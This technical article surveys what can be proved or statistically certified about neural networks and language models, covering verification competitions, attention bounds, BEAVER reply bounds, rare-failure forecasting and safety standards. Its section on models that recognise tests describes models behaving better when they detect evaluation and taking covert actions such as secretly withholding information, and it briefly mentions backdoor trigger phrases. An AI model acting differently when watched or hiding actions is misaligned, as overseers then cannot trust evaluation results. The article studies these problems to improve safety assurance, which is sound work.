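Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University describe Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, as "vibe-coded", meaning that Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8, wrote the code from their instructions. It combines most of the field's methods, including linear relaxation, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound. Wehbe and Bak call its branch-and-bound solver "maybe new".

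Vibecheck received no penalties in the main track. The organisers checked each of its 1,161 counterexamples by running the network on it, but they had no such check for its 1,947 proofs, so a user needs other evidence that the proofs are correct.

Agreement with another tool provides some evidence that reported proofs are correct. On 13 of the 24 benchmarks, α,β-CROWN settled every query. Vibecheck reported 1,286 proofs on those benchmarks, about two-thirds of its total, and would have lost points if α,β-CROWN had found a fully valid counterexample to any of them. So α,β-CROWN must have proved the same requirements, except perhaps where it returned a counterexample valid only within the tolerance. On the other 11 benchmarks, Vibecheck never reported more proofs than α,β-CROWN, although the two tools may not have proved the same queries.

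This evidence is encouraging but limited. The two tools share several methods, including the adjustment of slopes in linear relaxations, so they might also share a mistake. An engineer may also have a new query that only one tool can settle, and then there is no second answer to compare.

Code written by people also needs checking, as the bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT show. With a certificate, the user would have to trust the checker instead of the solver. The checker can be short enough for a person to read in full and perhaps prove correct. Developers could then let an AI system rewrite the solver as often as they liked, since a new bug might make the solver miss a proof but couldn't make the checker accept a false one.

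## What can be guaranteed about large language models

A language model wrote Vibecheck, and no verifier, including Vibecheck, can prove much about that model. A language model is a neural network that reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. To produce a reply, a program repeatedly runs the network, draws a token from these probabilities and adds it to the text, until it draws an end marker. Researchers have proved bounds for parts of such models and for their replies to single prompts, but not for everything a model might do.

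### The distance from current benchmarks

Llama-3.3-70B, a language model whose weights anyone can download, has about 500 times as many parameters as VGGNet-16, the largest network in VNN-COMP 2026.

The gap is much wider for transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models. The competition's two vision transformers have at most 76,000 parameters, about a millionth as many as Llama. Ladner and colleagues report that the benchmark's designers kept them to two or three layers with three attention heads each, and replaced layer normalisation with another standard operation. The two networks classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. α,β-CROWN still left 77 queries open, even though these change each colour value by at most one brightness step. A set of image generators includes some transformers and has networks of up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs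 vary.

The competition benchmark that comes closest to language is safeNLP. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, but the verifier examines only the small classifier that takes those numbers as input.

### Why attention is hard to bound

An attention head lets a transformer combine information from different tokens. It computes a query q for the current token, and a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ for each token it can read. It then computes

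sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d, aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ), output = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ,

where d is the length of the query. The weights aⱼ add up to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the values. The step that turns scores into weights is called softmax.

A change to the text can alter the query, the keys and the values together, and a verifier that bounds them separately ignores how they depend on each other. Suppose a head gives a token the weight 0.5 + t and the token's value is 1 − t, where t lies between −r and r. For small r, the product (0.5 + t)(1 − t) rises by at most about 0.5r above 0.5. Interval propagation multiplies the highest weight by the highest value, which gives a maximum rise of about 1.5r. This is about three times the true maximum, and shrinking the region further doesn't remove that factor of three.

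*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that an attention head's exact worst case can be computed in polynomial time if the query is fixed and the other tokens vary within boxes. If the query varies too, the problem is NP-hard even with two tokens, because the score then multiplies two unknowns, not because of the softmax. Once the scores can move by a constant amount, even approximating the worst case is hard.

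For changes of small size r, Ataei gives a method whose error is proportional to r² instead of r, so halving r cuts the error to about a quarter. On all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, its bounds were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. With earlier methods, it was unclear whether a loose bound on a head meant that the head was fragile or that the method was weak. Each bound covers only one head's contribution to the result, so it doesn't limit what the full model writes.

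### Regions of text and requirements without a formula

For images, a verifier can check a box of inputs in which every point is an image. Text has no such box, because there is no word halfway between "cat" and "dog". A verifier could in principle check every variant of a sentence, but a 20-word sentence with four synonyms for each word has about 95 trillion variants.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, deal with this by using the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. For each token, they take the smallest convex region that contains the lists for its synonyms. The combined region covers every version of the sentence with synonyms swapped in, but like the boxes in safeNLP, it also contains points that correspond to no sentence.

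Current verifiers can't propagate this region through a full language model. Ladner and Althoff therefore build a new region at each layer around the internal values of the altered sentences. A point between two sentences at the input may not lie between them at a later layer, so the results for individual layers don't combine into a proof about the whole model.

The verified system is a tool for interpreting language models. An interpretable replacement network imitates part of a language model and produces a short list of active features, each with a label in words. In one example, a request about cultivating a pathogen activated features about pathogens. After a word was replaced with a synonym, the main features concerned workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on them would have let the request through.

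For one such network, trained on GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff proved that at layer 1 it typically reproduces each internal value to within 1. That error is substantial, since GPT-2's own values shifted by similar amounts when the wording changed. The replacement became less accurate in later layers, and attacks confirmed that this was due to real errors, not only to loose proofs. Retraining the replacement network at layer 6 cut the proved error by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features could be proved to stay among the strongest. GPT-2 itself may be partly responsible, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction in 21% of cases.

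Even a better verifier would need a requirement to check. *Science of Safe AI* reports participants' definitions of safety, which range from "an autonomous car never drives above the speed limit" to "bad things do not happen". Only the first can be written as a verifier query. The paper also notes that a robot spilling water does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance, so whether an action is safe can depend on where it happens. Researchers who want guarantees about harmful text therefore replace the definition of harm with a program that marks each reply as acceptable or not. The guarantee then applies to the program's verdicts, even when they are wrong.

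### Compact proofs for a one-layer transformer

If the task is simple enough, researchers can prove facts about a transformer's behavior on every possible input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one layer with one attention head. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so the researchers could run each network on all of them and find its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%.

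They then looked for shorter proofs based on how the networks work. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller, and then copies what it attends to. So if the input contains 50 and 20, almost all the weight goes to 50.

One proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. For example, the proof covers the input (3, 17, 50, 20) by checking simpler inputs with the same largest and last numbers, such as (3, 3, 50, 20) and (17, 17, 50, 20). If the network is right on all of these, it must also be right on the original. The simpler inputs contain at most three different numbers, so the computation grows with the cube of the vocabulary size rather than the fourth power or more.

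Shorter proofs, which the researchers call sub-cubic, also assume the worst about parts of the network instead of calculating them for each combination.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy | Errors the proof allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% | 0.08% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| Best sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% | 29.8% |
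| The same without one refinement | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 34.9% | 65.1% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times less arithmetic than running every input. The accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points below the networks' actual accuracy, but this guarantee allows nearly 60 times as many errors as the networks make.

The refinement in the last row addresses a problem that also arises in the example network, where intervals let x₂ take two different values at once. Suppose one part of a transformer contributes −y and another contributes y plus a tiny term, with y between 0 and 10. Bounding the parts separately gives a lower bound of about −10 on their sum, although the true sum is near zero. The refinement moves the second part's average contribution into the first before bounding them, so most of the y terms cancel.

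All these results are proved lower bounds on average accuracy, with no confidence level. They assume every input is equally likely, so they don't cover inputs chosen by an adversary.

Proofs of this type also test explanations of how a network works. *Compact Proofs* found tighter bounds for networks whose attention scores fitted the simple explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes using such proofs as a general way to measure how accurate and simple a proposed explanation is.

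Large language models would be much harder to verify. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a proof cubic in vocabulary size would involve more than 100 trillion combinations, even for a one-layer network. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately and assumed that the small unexplained errors combined in the worst way, the resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude above the actual error, which made the proof useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel, and suggest replacing the worst case with a typical case, which would give an estimate instead of a proof.

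### Proved bounds on the reply to one prompt

A proof about a single prompt can avoid most of these difficulties, because it needs only the probabilities that the model outputs. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, bound the chance P that a model's reply to a given prompt passes a chosen check. The method is a form of branch and bound on the possible replies:

1. Start with L = 0 and U = 1, since nothing is known about P.
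2. Take the most probable unfinished beginning of a reply and run the model once to get the probability of every next token.
3. When a finished reply becomes the most probable item left, run the check. If the reply passes, add its probability to L. If it fails, subtract its probability from U.
4. Repeat until everything left is less probable than a chosen tolerance, or until the budget runs out.

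Suppose a prompt asks for a private email address. The model's first token is "No" with probability 0.6 and the address, which we treat as one token, with probability 0.3. After "No" the reply ends with probability 0.9, so the reply "No" has probability 0.54 and the lower bound L rises to 0.54. After the address the reply ends with probability 0.8, so this reply has probability 0.24 and the upper bound U falls to 0.76. After three runs of the model, we have proved that between 54% and 76% of replies pass.

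Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if U is below 0.9 and safe if L is at least 0.9. "Safe" is a weak label because up to one reply in ten may still fail. They tested five models on 300 prompts per task. In one task, the model completed C or C++ code and a rule-based detector looked for insecure patterns. In another, it continued a provocative text and a classifier scored the result for toxicity. Replies had at most 32 tokens.

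| Model (billions of parameters) | Code prompts: risky / safe / open | Toxicity prompts: risky / safe / open | Average bounds on the chance of a non-toxic reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (4) | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 | 68–91% |
| Gemma-3-12B (12) | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 | 3–32% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (14) | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 | 0.4–39% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (30) | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 | 57–79% |
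| Llama-3.3-70B (70) | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 | 2–24% |

These prompts combine difficult requests with instructions designed to make the model misbehave, so we can infer little about ordinary use from the figures. They do show that bounds can be proved for a model with 70 billion parameters, a size at which nobody can verify the network over a region of inputs. Each prompt took about two minutes.

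BEAVER certified the model as risky on 7.6 times as many toxicity prompts as a sampling method did. The sampling method counts only the exact probabilities of the replies it has seen, so drawing the same reply twice adds nothing. An ordinary statistical test would do much better. The budget of 2,500 runs is enough to generate 78 replies of 32 tokens, and 14 toxic replies among them would show with 95% confidence that the model exceeds the 10% limit. BEAVER's advantage over such a test is that its results are certain.

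Longer replies are a serious problem. If every token in the most likely reply has probability 0.9, the reply's probability is about 3% at 32 tokens but about 10⁻²³ at 500 tokens. No finished reply of that length would be likely enough to move the bounds noticeably. The method can still make progress if a violation appears early and no later text can undo it.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes the output much longer. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore sampled the reasoning and bounded only the short answer that followed. They tested two reasoning models. Among cases where the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check, they proved that the final answer had more than a 10% chance of failing in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other, a risk that an auditor who read only the reasoning would have missed.

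### Certificates for a distribution of prompts

A tester can assess a model's behaviour across many prompts by drawing a random sample from a stated distribution. Isha Chaudhary and colleagues developed certificates of this kind, called QuaCer, for bias and knowledge comprehension. They define a large family of prompts with a random procedure, draw a sample and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the model's success rate over the family. Wadhwa and colleagues cite later work that extends statistical certification to multi-turn conversations and to agents that choose between tools.

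BEAVER can supply the result for each sampled prompt. With 300 prompts per task, Wadhwa and colleagues obtained these lower limits, all with 95% confidence:

- At least 42% of the prompts in the privacy distribution are risky for each of the five models, meaning that the model has more than a 10% chance of revealing an email address from a leaked collection.
- At least 27% of the code prompts are risky for every model, and at least 46% for Llama-3.3-70B.
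- At least 83% of the toxicity prompts are risky for Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.3-70B, compared with at least 14% for Qwen3-4B and 26% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

The result for each prompt is certain, so the confidence level reflects only the uncertainty from sampling prompts. The true shares of risky prompts may be higher, because prompts that BEAVER left undecided count as not risky.

The distributions are narrower than their names imply. The code distribution combines 32 coding requests with a collection of adversarial instructions. The certificate covers all combinations of these, but not other requests or jailbreaks. Drawing more prompts would narrow the interval but would not broaden the distribution.

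### Failures too rare to sample

If a model gives no harmful reply in 3,000 random tests, then, with 95% confidence, its harmful reply rate is at most 0.1% under the test distribution. If people then use it a billion times, this bound allows a million harmful replies. Showing that at most one is expected would take about three billion tests without a harmful reply.

BEAVER's search does include unlikely replies, but it doesn't close this gap. On the toxicity prompts, it left on average 21% to 39% of the total probability undecided. To prove that fewer than one reply in a million is toxic, it would have to leave less than a millionth of the probability undecided.

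Forecasting methods go further by assuming that a pattern in the tests continues. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) estimates the probability of a particular bad behaviour for each test prompt. This is often possible even if the behaviour never occurs during testing, because the tester can multiply the model's token probabilities for a specific harmful reply. The paper then studies how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts.

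In a simplified example, the worst of 1,000 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 10,000 has a one-in-100,000 chance. If the chance keeps growing tenfold with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of ten million will have a 1% chance. The actual method fits the trend on a transformed scale. Jones and colleagues found that it could predict behaviour at up to a thousand times as many queries as they had used.

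This is useful evidence about scale, but the result is an estimate. If a model behaves badly only when a prompt contains a secret phrase, a sample without that phrase would show no trend toward the failure, just as multi-level splitting would miss a tiny patch away from the main peak.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, studies how often a random input makes a small transformer choose one particular rare token. One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the model choose that token more often, then corrects for the change. For example, if a tester makes certain inputs 1,000 times as likely, each one counts one-thousandth as much in the estimate.

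Another approach fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolates to the point where the model would output the rare token. This can give an estimate above zero without any examples of the failure. Both approaches did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. Neither gives a guarantee, because the search may miss an important group of inputs and the fitted distribution may have the wrong tail.

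### Models that recognise tests

All these samples and forecasts rely on the assumption that test prompts resemble those in deployment. A capable model can break this assumption without changing between testing and deployment if it responds to features that are common in tests and rare elsewhere, such as an artificial scenario or an unusually convenient opportunity to cheat.

Suppose a model misbehaves on 5% of realistic prompts but never on prompts it recognises as tests. If it recognises every test, it will always pass a set of 299, and the tester will claim with 95% confidence that it misbehaves at most 1% of the time. If it recognises 90% of the tests, it will still pass all 299 in about 22% of attempts. Adding more tests that the model can recognise doesn't solve the problem.

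A tester who knew how often the model recognizes tests could correct for this. If at least 10% of the tests are indistinguishable from real use, a 1% bound on all tests becomes a 10% bound on real use. But nobody can read the recognition rate directly from a model, and the model's reasoning may not show that it has recognized a test.

Experiments by Apollo Research and OpenAI suggest that differences between a model's behaviour in tests and in use are a practical concern. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information. In their tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models' reasoning often showed awareness of being evaluated, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions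 less common. The rate in use may therefore be higher than 0.4%, and running more of the same tests would only make the estimate of the test rate more precise.

A proof that covers every input holds even if the model behaves differently when it detects a test, because the proof also covers inputs that the model would treat as real use. BEAVER's bound for a single prompt also holds if the model detects that the prompt is a test, but the bound doesn't apply to a more realistic version of the prompt.

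### Guaranteed Safe AI

The hope of getting proofs that cover real use is behind a proposal by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They want developers of powerful AI to supply three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
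- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The proposal allows verifiers of different strengths. From weakest to strongest, they offer no quantitative guarantee, testing, statistical bounds, or a formal proof. A project can therefore belong to the programme without proving everything, but the strength of its claim depends on which verifier it uses.

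An AI system could write a small controller or propose a plan, and supply a proof with it for a separate program to check. The verifier would then not need to examine the whole language model. Proof certificates from untrusted solvers are checked in the same way.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that a proof is about symbols, while the dangers are in the physical world. Proving that a system will not help cause a pandemic, for example, would require an accurate model of human biology and detailed data about its current state, and he doubts that anyone will have either soon. This is a strong objection to promises about large, open-ended dangers. The example network has the same weakness on a small scale. If we assume that a sensor never reports more than 0.8, a verifier can prove that the danger score never exceeds 1.8, but a faulty sensor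 could still send 1 and produce a score of 2.

A cautious world model can partly meet the objection because it can allow for a wide range of outcomes, as an over-approximation does, instead of predicting exactly what will happen. But if the range is too wide, it will include a disaster for almost every action, and the verifier won't be able to prove any useful system safe. The approach therefore looks most promising for machines in limited surroundings, where engineers can describe both the physics and the danger, and least promising for a chatbot that talks to the public.

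In 2026 the verifier is still a bottleneck, even without a world model. Gross and colleagues present compact proofs as a step toward verified AI of this kind, but the transformers they verify only pick the largest of four numbers. Ladner and Althoff still describe verifying an entire language model as a vision for future work.

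## Choosing the kind of guarantee for a safety argument

No engineer can prove everything about a system, so a safety argument has to use proofs for some claims and tests for others. Which claims need a proof depends partly on what "safe" means, and safety engineers disagree about that.

### The binary and probabilistic views

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, describe two views of system safety. On the binary view, engineers make a system safe by finding the boundary between safe and unsafe operation and keeping the system on the right side of it. On the probabilistic view, a system is safe if it fails rarely enough, so engineers have to measure how often it fails. Bensalem and colleagues favour the probabilistic view for complex systems that contain AI.

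In the example network with T = 1.9, s(x) never exceeds x₁ + 1, so every input with x₁ ≤ 0.9 is safe. An engineer with the binary view would block all other inputs. An engineer with the probabilistic view would calculate that 2.56% of uniformly distributed inputs break the requirement and ask whether the application can tolerate that.

A boundary is attractive mainly because it holds no matter who chooses the inputs or how often the system runs. An operator can also use it to avoid failures, which isn't possible with a rate of 2.56% alone. Some engineers reject failure probabilities for design faults altogether. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their earlier work, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) report that practitioners they respect consider these probabilities infeasible to establish and "a dangerous temptation for self-delusion".

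The usual reply is that a faulty program fails every time it receives the same bad input, but bad inputs arrive unpredictably, so failures still have a rate. Butler and Finelli make this point in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, even though they think nobody can measure the very low rates that matter most. Littlewood and Strigini add that disagreements about certification methods are really about which method leads to fewer accidents, and that this is a question about probabilities.

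The best argument for the probabilistic view is practical. Nobody can find the whole boundary of a network that recognises pedestrians, and Bensalem and colleagues doubt that a perfect model exists for any real application, because failures are easy to find. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* that a network will very rarely withstand every change to every input, so a yes-or-no answer about the worst case is not very informative. Since some risk is acceptable in every practical application, they would rather know what proportion of inputs fail.

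A defender of the binary view can answer that an average failure rate doesn't show where the failures occur. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 10,000 overall may miss nearly everyone at one crossing when the sun is low, and the people who use that crossing then bear most of the risk.

Bensalem and colleagues also suggest that the boundary may look blurred because AI algorithms behave non-deterministically. This is less convincing, because a trained classifier gives the same output for the same input, apart from rounding, so its boundary is sharp but hard to find. Their proposal combines the two views by adding a monitor that rejects inputs unlike those the network has handled well, which is a kind of boundary, and then estimating how often the monitored network fails.

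### Five questions, in order

An engineer can usually choose a kind of guarantee by asking whether the requirement is formal, who chooses the inputs, how bad one failure would be, whether anyone knows the operational profile, and how large the network and input region are. The order matters because an early answer can rule out a guarantee that a later answer would support.

A verifier can't prove a requirement that has no formula, such as "the network recognises every pedestrian". A person can still check the network's answers on 2,995 random images, so the guarantee for an informal requirement is usually statistical. Local robustness is a formal substitute for part of the requirement, but the substitution needs a separate justification.

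If an adversary chooses the inputs, the engineer needs a bound on the worst case. Most statistical methods can't provide one, though randomised smoothing can.

The more harm one failure can do, the lower the failure rate has to be. For an app that sorts holiday photos, one failure in a thousand uses is acceptable, and sampling can show that the app does no worse. If one failure could kill hundreds of people, the required rate may be too low for sampling to confirm. Because certification takes a lot of computation, Kwiatkowska and Zhang recommend reserving it for safety-critical and security-critical uses, and suggest diagnostic methods that need less computation elsewhere. Different failures of the same network may also need different treatment. In an example by Dong and colleagues, labelling a red traffic light green is dangerous, while the opposite mistake only affects performance. An engineer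 could try to prove that the first mistake never happens and only estimate how often the second does.

The severity of a possible harm can also be a reason not to choose the most cautious bound. Participants in the workshop behind *Science of Safe AI* worried that overestimating worst cases could make systems overly cautious and therefore less safe. For example, a car that brakes hard for every shadow could be hit from behind.

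The operational profile is specific to a place and its users. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and that nobody knows how to convert test results from one environment to another. If the profile is unknown, a proof over the whole region avoids the problem. Without such a proof, the engineer first has to collect data from real use.

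Sampling does not require a mathematical description of the profile, only random inputs from it. The zero-failure formula has no term for the number of possible inputs, so 2,995 samples support the same claim for a network with two input variables as for one with 150,528. Dong and colleagues say instead that classical statistical methods need very large samples for images because there are so many possible images. Having many input variables does make it hard to describe the profile and to find rare failures.

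The sizes of the network and the region come last because they determine which of the desirable guarantees are feasible. Bensalem and colleagues wrote in 2023 that one-sided methods could handle up to about 10,000 hidden units. Such limits depend heavily on the region, as the results for the much larger VGGNet-16 showed.

| | Boolean | Approximate | Anytime | Statistical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A formula with a fixed limit | A formula | A formula about a meaningful quantity, such as a distance | Any check that a person or program can apply to one output |
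| Who chooses the inputs | Anyone, including an adversary | Anyone, including an adversary | Anyone, for a bound on the worst case | Nature or ordinary users |
| One failure | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable above a certain size | Acceptable at a stated rate |
| Operational profile | Not needed | Not needed | Needed only for bounds on a probability | Needed |
| Network and region | Small enough to settle every case | Larger, if loose bounds are enough | Few varying inputs, or a small network | Any size |
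| What it leaves unproved | Anything outside the region, and the whole query after a timeout | Whether a requirement it can't prove is false | Where the true value lies between the bounds | That any particular input is safe, and any claim about inputs from another distribution |

Engineers can sometimes change the answers. They can narrow the region with a monitor, retrain the network to make it easier to verify, or use a smaller network for the critical decision. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argued that formal verification of life-critical systems is feasible only if engineers design the systems for it. If engineers wait until the network is finished to choose a guarantee, they may therefore be able to get only a statistical one.

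### Very low failure rates

Aviation and nuclear power regulators often ask for extremely low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini write that civil aircraft are commonly required to have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

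Showing at 95% confidence that a system fails at most once in a billion demands takes about 3 × 10⁹ trials without a failure, by the zero-failure formula in the previous section on sampling. If each trial takes a tenth of a second, 1,000 computers could finish in three and a half days.

Systems that run continuously are much harder to test because the requirement limits the probability of failure per hour or per flight. Butler and Finelli consider a flight-control program that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ in a 10-hour mission. Such a program fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. To meet the same requirement at ten inputs per second, the program's failure probability per input can be only 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

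Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior belief and updates it with evidence, doesn't avoid the problem. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who starts with no opinion and sees t₀ hours without failure should give probability

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

to another t hours without failure. After 1,000 good hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one half. To expect a billion hours with even odds, this observer would have to watch a billion hours first. An observer with a strong prior belief needs less testing, but then most of the confidence comes from the belief.

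A good record with similar products gives only limited support for such a belief. If a development method has produced ultra-reliable software in all ten previous uses, the same kind of calculation gives a probability of 11/12 that it will succeed again. That leaves an 8% chance that the next product will not meet the requirement, even if the projects are comparable.

Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that faster computers have removed part of the obstacle for systems that engineers can simulate, but pointed out that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment recognises every wrong answer. The profile also becomes critical. Suppose the simulator never produces a type of input that makes up one in a million real inputs, and the network fails on every input of that type. The true failure rate is then at least 10⁻⁶, a thousand times the target, and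 three billion simulated successes would not reveal it.

A proof can rule out all failures in a region without any of these trials. But to get a failure rate from it, someone has to judge how likely the proof is to be correct and to describe the real system. If an assessor is 99% sure of this, and the system would fail on at most one demand in 1,000 if the assessor were mistaken, the probability of failure on the next demand is at most 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵. To reach 10⁻⁹ with the same one-in-1,000 limit, the assessor would have to be 99.9999% sure.

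Nobody has good data for such judgements. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody recorded how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. VNN-COMP now provides a little such data for neural networks. Requirements have also become stricter. The protection system of the British nuclear power station Sizewell B had a target of 10⁻⁷ failures per demand, while the proposed UK EPR reactor had a target of 10⁻⁹.

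### A proof and a sample in one argument

An engineer can often get a much lower bound by combining a proof with random tests. Suppose a verifier has proved the requirement on a part of the input region that accounts for 97% of operational use. The engineer then draws 2,995 random inputs from the remaining 3%, in proportion to their use, and the network passes on all of them. With 95% confidence, at most 0.1% of inputs in the remaining part fail. The probability of failure per demand is therefore at most

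0.97 × 0 + 0.03 × 0.001 = 3 × 10⁻⁵.

Random tests alone would need about 100,000 trials without a failure to support the same claim.

This situation can arise in the example network with T = 2 and uniformly distributed inputs. After five halvings, branch and bound leaves open only a strip covering 3.1% of the square. If the engineer stops there and 2,995 random points in the strip all pass, at most 0.0031% of inputs break the requirement, with 95% confidence. Ten more halvings would prove about the same bound with certainty, and with only two inputs they would take almost no time. Sampling becomes worthwhile for larger networks, where each further reduction in the open part can take far more computation than the last.

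The saving is smaller if the inputs have to come from real use. To collect 2,995 inputs from a part that accounts for 3% of use, the engineer has to record about 100,000 inputs, as many as sampling alone would need, but has to label and test only the 2,995. If a simulator can produce inputs from the 3% directly, the engineer also has far fewer inputs to collect.

The bound depends on the 97% figure. If the unproved part accounts for 10% of use, the bound rises to 10⁻⁴. The engineer will usually have estimated this share from data, so the calculation should also include its uncertainty. For example, if 970 of 1,000 recorded inputs fall in the proved part, the engineer can split the 5% risk of error equally between the two estimates. The unproved part then accounts for at most 4.3% of use and fails on at most 0.12% of its inputs, so the combined bound is about 5 × 10⁻⁵.

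Several other assumptions matter:

- The proof is correct and applies to the deployed program, including its rounding.
- The engineer fixed the boundary of the proved part before drawing the sample, and did not move it to exclude a failure.
- The samples are independent, and the test recognises every failure.
- Meeting the formal requirement is the same as giving a correct answer.

The argument still holds if a few samples fail. With two failures in 2,995 samples, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.21% for the unproved part, and the combined bound is 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. These bounds are no longer valid if an adversary picks the inputs, because every input could then come from the unproved 3%.

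### From robustness to correctness

The assumption that an input covered by a proof gets the correct answer is especially weak for classifiers. A classifier that answers "dog" for every image is perfectly robust, so Dong and colleagues accept robustness as evidence of reliability only if the robust answer is also the true label. They call this "astuteness".

The true label must also be the same throughout the region. Dong and colleagues rely on an observation about standard image datasets, which they call r-separation. Any two images with different true labels are at least 2r apart, and r is normally three to seven times the radius that robustness studies use. A small region around a labelled image should therefore contain no image with a different true label. However, r-separation has only been observed in certain datasets, not proved in general, and it could fail where a label depends on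 a small detail, such as one digit on a distant speed limit sign.

Coverage is harder to achieve for photographs. Suppose a verifier proves that a network classifies a stored photograph correctly even if every colour value changes by up to two brightness steps. A second photograph from nearly the same position will probably differ by more than two steps in at least one of its many thousands of values, so the proof won't cover it. Even millions of such proofs might cover almost none of the network's future inputs. Proving 97% is much more realistic for a network that takes a few physical quantities, such as speed and distance.

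Dong and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require perfect robustness anywhere. It estimates the operational profile from a dataset and the proportion of misclassified inputs near each data point. A statistical model then combines these into an estimate, or a confidence bound, for the probability of misclassification on a random input. If regions A₁, A₂ and so on cover all inputs without overlapping, this probability is

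λ = Σᵢ P(Aᵢ) × (share of inputs in Aᵢ that the network misclassifies),

where P(Aᵢ) is the share of operational use in region Aᵢ. The argument with 97% and 3% is a special case with two regions, in which a proof sets one of the error shares to zero.

Suppose three regions account for 60%, 37% and 3% of use, and the network misclassifies 0.001%, 0.01% and 1% of their inputs. The overall misclassification rate is 0.034%, and almost nine-tenths of it comes from the region with 3% of use. An engineer who wants to improve the system should start there, even though a test set drawn from ordinary use would contain few examples from that region.

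This method suits image classifiers better than a proof does, because a region where the network is nearly always right can still count toward the result. However, both factors in the formula have to be estimated. An error in the estimated profile changes the result even if every local measurement is exact, and the method has to extrapolate from the data points to inputs that resemble none of them.

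### Standards and regulators

IEC 61508, a general international standard for the safety of electronic systems, uses the probability of failure on demand as its measure for safety functions that rarely have to act. Bensalem and colleagues show that this probability equals a classifier's error rate under its operational profile, the distribution of inputs it receives in use. A statistical guarantee therefore fits the standard's measure directly, while a Boolean proof needs a further argument about how many of those inputs fall in the proved region.

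SIL 4, the strictest level in the standard, corresponds to 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ failures per demand for such functions. The 3 × 10⁻⁵ in the combined argument falls in this range, but SIL 4 also requires following the development practices that the standard prescribes. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the 2010 edition highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4, but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

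It is unclear what compliance with these practices shows. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini called it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 had still not agreed on what following the practices for a given level implies about a system's reliability. They also criticized DO-178B, a standard for aircraft software. In their summary, its position was that regulators require a very low failure probability, nobody can prove it in practice, and so regulators accept another, insufficient method. They admitted that some people called this summary a caricature.

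Older safety standards mostly cover malfunctions, but a neural network can produce a dangerous output even when every part works as designed. ISO 21448 addresses hazards caused by limited performance or an incomplete specification. A typical example is a network that fails to detect a pedestrian in unusual clothing.

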